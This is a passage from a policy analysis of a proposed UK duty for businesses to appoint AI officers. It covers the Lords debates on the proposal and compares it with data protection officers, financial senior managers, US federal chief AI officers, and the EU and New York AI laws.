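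The opposition came from Lord Holmes's own party. Lord Sharpe of Epsom, speaking for the Conservative front bench, listed the "mandatory appointment of AI officers" among several proposed amendments he thought too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. He said some of them risked duplicating data protection law, and he worried about employers who use AI for low-risk work such as planning rotas or running payroll. The worry about rotas is reasonable, though software that allocates shifts can significantly affect a worker's income. The AI officer duty was less rigid than some of the others, because it would have prescribed who was responsible but left the methods open.

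Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister, answered amendments 289 and 290 together. She agreed that AI should be used ethically and pointed to data protection law, which has safeguards for decisions made solely by automated means and for other uses of AI that involve personal data. She did not mention the AI officer or say who inside a business should be responsible for checking the software before it affects anyone.

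Lord Holmes tried again at report stage on 21 July with amendment 169, which he said he had taken mostly from his own bill. He said less than before about how light the duty would be and more about its benefits, describing the AI officer as a "positive, vibrant, dynamic role". Lord Freyberg, a crossbencher, gave the clearest argument for the amendment, saying it would ensure that "someone is directly accountable" for the ethical and unbiased use of AI, according to Westminster Brief. He urged peers to support Lord Holmes's amendments but admitted that the government was most unlikely to accept them.

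Baroness Jones listed amendment 169 at the start of her reply. She then answered Lord Holmes's amendments on copyright, workers' data and recruitment, but never returned to the AI officer. The closest she came was to mention AI management essentials, a voluntary tool the government was developing to help businesses, especially smaller ones, govern their use of AI. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had opened the debate, complained that the government seemed "allergic to doing anything with any teeth".

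Neither debate ended in a vote on AI officers. The Employment Rights Act became law in December 2025 without a provision for them, and the Labour government had still not said whether it objected to the idea itself or only to putting it in that bill.

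## How do comparable officer duties work, and do they change conduct?

The closest existing models for clause 4 are the data protection officer, the senior manager in a British financial firm and the chief AI officer in a US federal agency. Each role comes with powers or protections that clause 4 leaves out. Much of the evidence on whether these roles improve conduct comes from officers' and firms' accounts of themselves.

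| | AI officer under clause 4 | Data protection officer | Senior manager in finance | US federal chief AI officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must have one** | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI | Public bodies, and organisations that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale | Most regulated financial firms | Federal executive agencies |
| **Main duty** | Ensure that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination | Advise on the law and monitor compliance | Run a defined area and take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in it | Promote AI and oversee how the agency manages its risks |
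| **Independence or power** | None stated | Freedom from instructions, and protection from dismissal for doing the job | Executive authority over the area | Senior rank, and power to waive safeguards |
| **Who answers for failure** | Left to regulations | The organisation | The firm, and the manager if she did not take reasonable steps | The agency, which must stop using AI that fails the safeguards |

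### Data protection officers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required certain organisations to have a data protection officer since 2018, and the UK kept the requirement after leaving the EU. Article 37 applies it to public bodies and to organisations whose core activities involve large-scale, systematic monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive information, such as health data or criminal records. Hospitals and online advertising networks therefore need an officer. The café with its chatbot doesn't, and the recruitment agency with 12 staff probably doesn't either.

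Article 37 also covers some practical points that clause 4 left open. The data protection officer must have expert knowledge of data protection law and can be an outside contractor. A group of companies can share an officer. The organisation must publish the officer's contact details and send them to the regulator.

Article 39 of the UK GDPR requires a data protection officer to advise the organisation, monitor whether it follows the law, advise on impact assessments for risky projects and deal with the regulator. She does not have to ensure that the organisation complies, and if it breaks the law, the regulator fines the organisation. The regulator can also fine a UK organisation up to £8.7 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for failing to appoint an officer or not giving her the position the law requires.

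Article 38 of the GDPR requires an organisation to involve its data protection officer early, give her enough resources and let her see the data and how staff use it. She reports directly to the highest level of management. Nobody may instruct her on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it.

A data protection officer who also decides how the organisation uses personal data would be checking her own work, so the GDPR bars her from other duties that create a conflict of interest. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

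A similar rule would be a problem for clause 4, because the owner of a small firm could not be its AI officer and also choose its software. Clause 4 describes an executive, so the Senior Managers Regime is the closer model, even though the title "AI officer" sounds more like "data protection officer".

The last Conservative government's Data Protection and Digital Information Bill would have moved data protection in the same direction by replacing the data protection officer with a "senior responsible individual" drawn from top management. Like Lord Holmes's first bill, it fell when Parliament dissolved in May 2024. Labour's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept the data protection officer.

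During 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated whether data protection officers in Europe had the position and resources that the GDPR requires, according to DLA Piper's *EDPB coordinated enforcement action identifies areas of improvement* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the authorities together, announced the results in January 2024 in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

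A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024) reports that most of the data protection officers interviewed said they had the necessary skills, received training, had clear tasks and could act independently, which the Board found encouraging. But these officers were describing their own jobs to the authorities that enforce the rules, and an officer whose boss pressures her may not want to say so. The Board also reported obstacles, including organisations that had no officer when the law required one, officers without enough resources, and conflicts of interest.

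Even if every officer had reported full independence, this would have shown only that organisations follow the rules about officers, not that they lose less data or treat people more fairly. Comparing breaches at organisations with and without officers would be misleading without careful adjustment, because the law requires officers where the risks are greatest.

### Senior managers in finance

The Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016, after the financial crisis, and now covers most regulated financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) deals with how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, deals with the soundness of banks and insurers.

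A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The regulator assesses whether the candidate is fit and proper. A written statement of responsibilities sets out which parts of the business she answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can punish her as well as the firm. To punish her, it must show that she failed to take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take.

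These rules deal with much of the scapegoat problem. A board that wanted a junior employee to take the blame would have to persuade a regulator to approve him, and the written statement makes it harder to shift responsibility after something goes wrong. The manager also does not break the law merely because something in her area failed, a defence that clause 4 would have denied the AI officer under the duty on use.

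In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved customers' accounts to a new computer system that used technology from a supplier. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620, under a conduct rule based on reasonable steps, because he had not done enough to make sure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly.

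The owner of the recruitment agency would face a similar problem if her supplier's CV tool turned out to be biased. Under a reasonable-steps rule, she could cite the test results she had requested and the rejected CVs that someone had reread. Under clause 4, those checks would not be a defence, although regulations might reduce the penalty.

#### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The government and both regulators want to halve the burden of the regime. They consulted on reforms in July 2025 and made the first changes in April 2026. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, the firm now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement, whereas before it had to obtain approval within that time, according to the FCA (2026). The replacement can do the job until the regulator decides, and must follow the conduct rules in the meantime, under the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026). The regulators also raised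 many of the size thresholds for their strictest requirements by 30%.

Bigger changes need an Act of Parliament. The Financial Services and Markets Bill would remove the statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own, according to Linklaters' *Parliament introduces new bill to reform parts of UK financial services regulation*. The government also plans to let firms notify regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval. The bill appeared to be at committee stage in the Commons on 27 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

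On 22 October the regulators set out how they would use this freedom. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that larger firms and firms supervised by both regulators would vet candidates for some senior roles and notify the regulator. Managers would remain personally liable on the same terms as now. The FCA accepted that it might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers gave a blunter warning in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples*. The consultation is open until 22 January 2027.

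The reforms therefore weaken the checks made before an appointment but keep the liability that follows a failure. An AI officer duty could copy the liability more easily than the prior approval. The FCA's latest quarterly figures show that it decided 94.7% of senior manager applications within two months. A wait of that length may be tolerable for a bank hiring a finance director, but no regulator could vet anything like 1.6 million AI officers.

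The regime is also expensive. EconoTimes reported an FCA estimate that the October proposals would cut firms' compliance costs by £229.9 million a year, or about 53%.

£229.9 million ÷ 0.53 = about £434 million a year in current costs

A large part of the £434 million concerns less senior staff. Firms must certify every year that certain employees are fit for their jobs, and the proposals would end that requirement for about 139,000 people. Making senior managers accountable therefore costs less than £434 million, perhaps much less.

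#### What firms say, and what they do

Firms generally speak well of personal accountability. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation of the regime, a large majority of surveyed firms said the rules had improved behaviour, though banks have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working.

The Treasury's 2025 consultation drew 58 responses from banks, insurers, trade associations, consumer representatives and others. Most supported fewer senior management roles as long as individuals remained accountable, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Some also called the annual certificates a formality, and others complained about having to rewrite statements of responsibilities after minor changes, such as temporary cover for an absent manager.

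The government concluded that several statutory requirements do not further improve governance or conduct. That may be right, but the evidence in its response was mostly opinion, and many of the opinions came from firms that would save money. The response did not compare misconduct before and after the regime began.

Several firms complained that the UK's accountability rules put off foreign candidates, particularly Americans. If so, executives take the threat of personal liability seriously enough to turn down jobs over it. This doesn't show that those who accept the jobs behave better, and the rules could be driving away careful people as well as reckless ones.

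Counting fines wouldn't show whether officer duties change conduct. A small number could mean that managers are careful or that regulators find it hard to prove what a reasonable manager would have done. The TSB case shows that regulators can punish an individual executive for a technology failure. Showing that it changed anyone else's conduct would require evidence that other banks started checking their suppliers more thoroughly as a result.

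### Chief AI officers in the US government

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, told federal agencies in March 2024 to designate chief AI officers within 60 days. Its memorandum, M-24-10, made the officers responsible for coordinating their agencies' use of AI, promoting innovation and managing risk. It did not require private companies to appoint anyone.

The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in April 2025 but kept the officers. The new memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), required each agency to retain or designate one within 60 days. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) described the role as one of several features preserved from the Biden years. But a White House fact sheet recast the officers as "change agents and AI advocates",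 according to the government technology news outlet MeriTalk (2025).

M-25-21 is much more specific than clause 4 about who can do the job. An agency may choose an existing official, such as its chief information officer, but that person must have significant expertise in AI. At the biggest agencies the officer must hold a rank equivalent to the senior executive service, the top layer of the civil service, while smaller agencies can appoint someone less senior. Every officer must have enough authority to carry out the role and deal regularly with the agency's leaders.

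The officer advises the head of the agency, keeps a list of its AI uses and sets up processes for checking "high-impact" AI. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards required for these systems include testing before use and an assessment of likely effects. An agency must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them.

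At the biggest agencies, a deputy secretary or equivalent chairs a board that oversees AI, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. The board includes people responsible for law, privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity and budgets. It closely resembles the team that Ropes & Gray recommended for companies, and it shows that an organisation can have both a named officer and a team. The officer does not personally answer for every decision, because M-25-21 directs agencies to let trained officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level.

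The officer's most striking power is to waive a safeguard for a particular system. She can do this if following the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. She must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and she cannot delegate the decision. The agency must publish a summary, as far as the law and government policy allow.

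Giving this power to an official whose job includes promoting AI is a little awkward. Under the GDPR, a similar mix of promotion and enforcement would be a conflict of interest. M-25-21 reduces the problem by requiring an independent review of high-impact uses before an official accepts the risk. But it does not give the chief AI officer the protection from instructions and dismissal that a data protection officer has, and it sets no personal penalty for doing the job badly.

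The chief AI officer role was meant to continue after the first round of appointments. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish compliance plans every two years until 2036, and the council where chief AI officers from the biggest agencies meet is due to run until April 2030.

A 2025 MeriTalk study drew on the views of 10 federal chief AI officers. They can explain what the job is like, but they are too few to represent the whole government and poorly placed to judge their own effect. The agencies' published lists of AI uses and waivers are a more promising source. A researcher could check whether agencies with more senior officers grant fewer waivers or shut down more failing systems, though an agency might grant few waivers only because it uses little high-impact AI.

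### What AI laws ask of companies

Neither the EU's AI Act nor New York's law on the most powerful models requires companies to appoint an AI officer like the one in clause 4. The EU's Act comes closer, because Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation can choose several people and need not give them a special title or publish their names.

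High-risk systems include tools for selecting job applicants and judging whether individuals are creditworthy, two of the uses that worried Lord Holmes. A recruitment agency in the EU would therefore need competent people to oversee its CV-ranking tool, but a café using a chatbot to write menus would not. The agency would also have to make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. The AI Act places the main duties about training data on the supplier, which avoids one of the odder results of clause 4. Fines for breaking Article 26 fall on the organisation and can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

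These duties have not started yet because the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). They will apply to recruitment, credit and the other uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Nobody can yet measure whether the duty to assign competent people improves how employers and lenders use AI.

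New York dropped a requirement that large developers designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. The original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included this requirement as part of a published safety protocol. The amended version replaced that protocol with a "frontier AI framework", according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

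The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe their "internal governance practices" but not to put a senior person in charge. This part of the law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must give a new state office the names of three contacts, who receive government inquiries and whose details the office may not publish. If a developer breaks its own framework or fails to report a serious incident, the company faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the law sets no penalty for the contacts.
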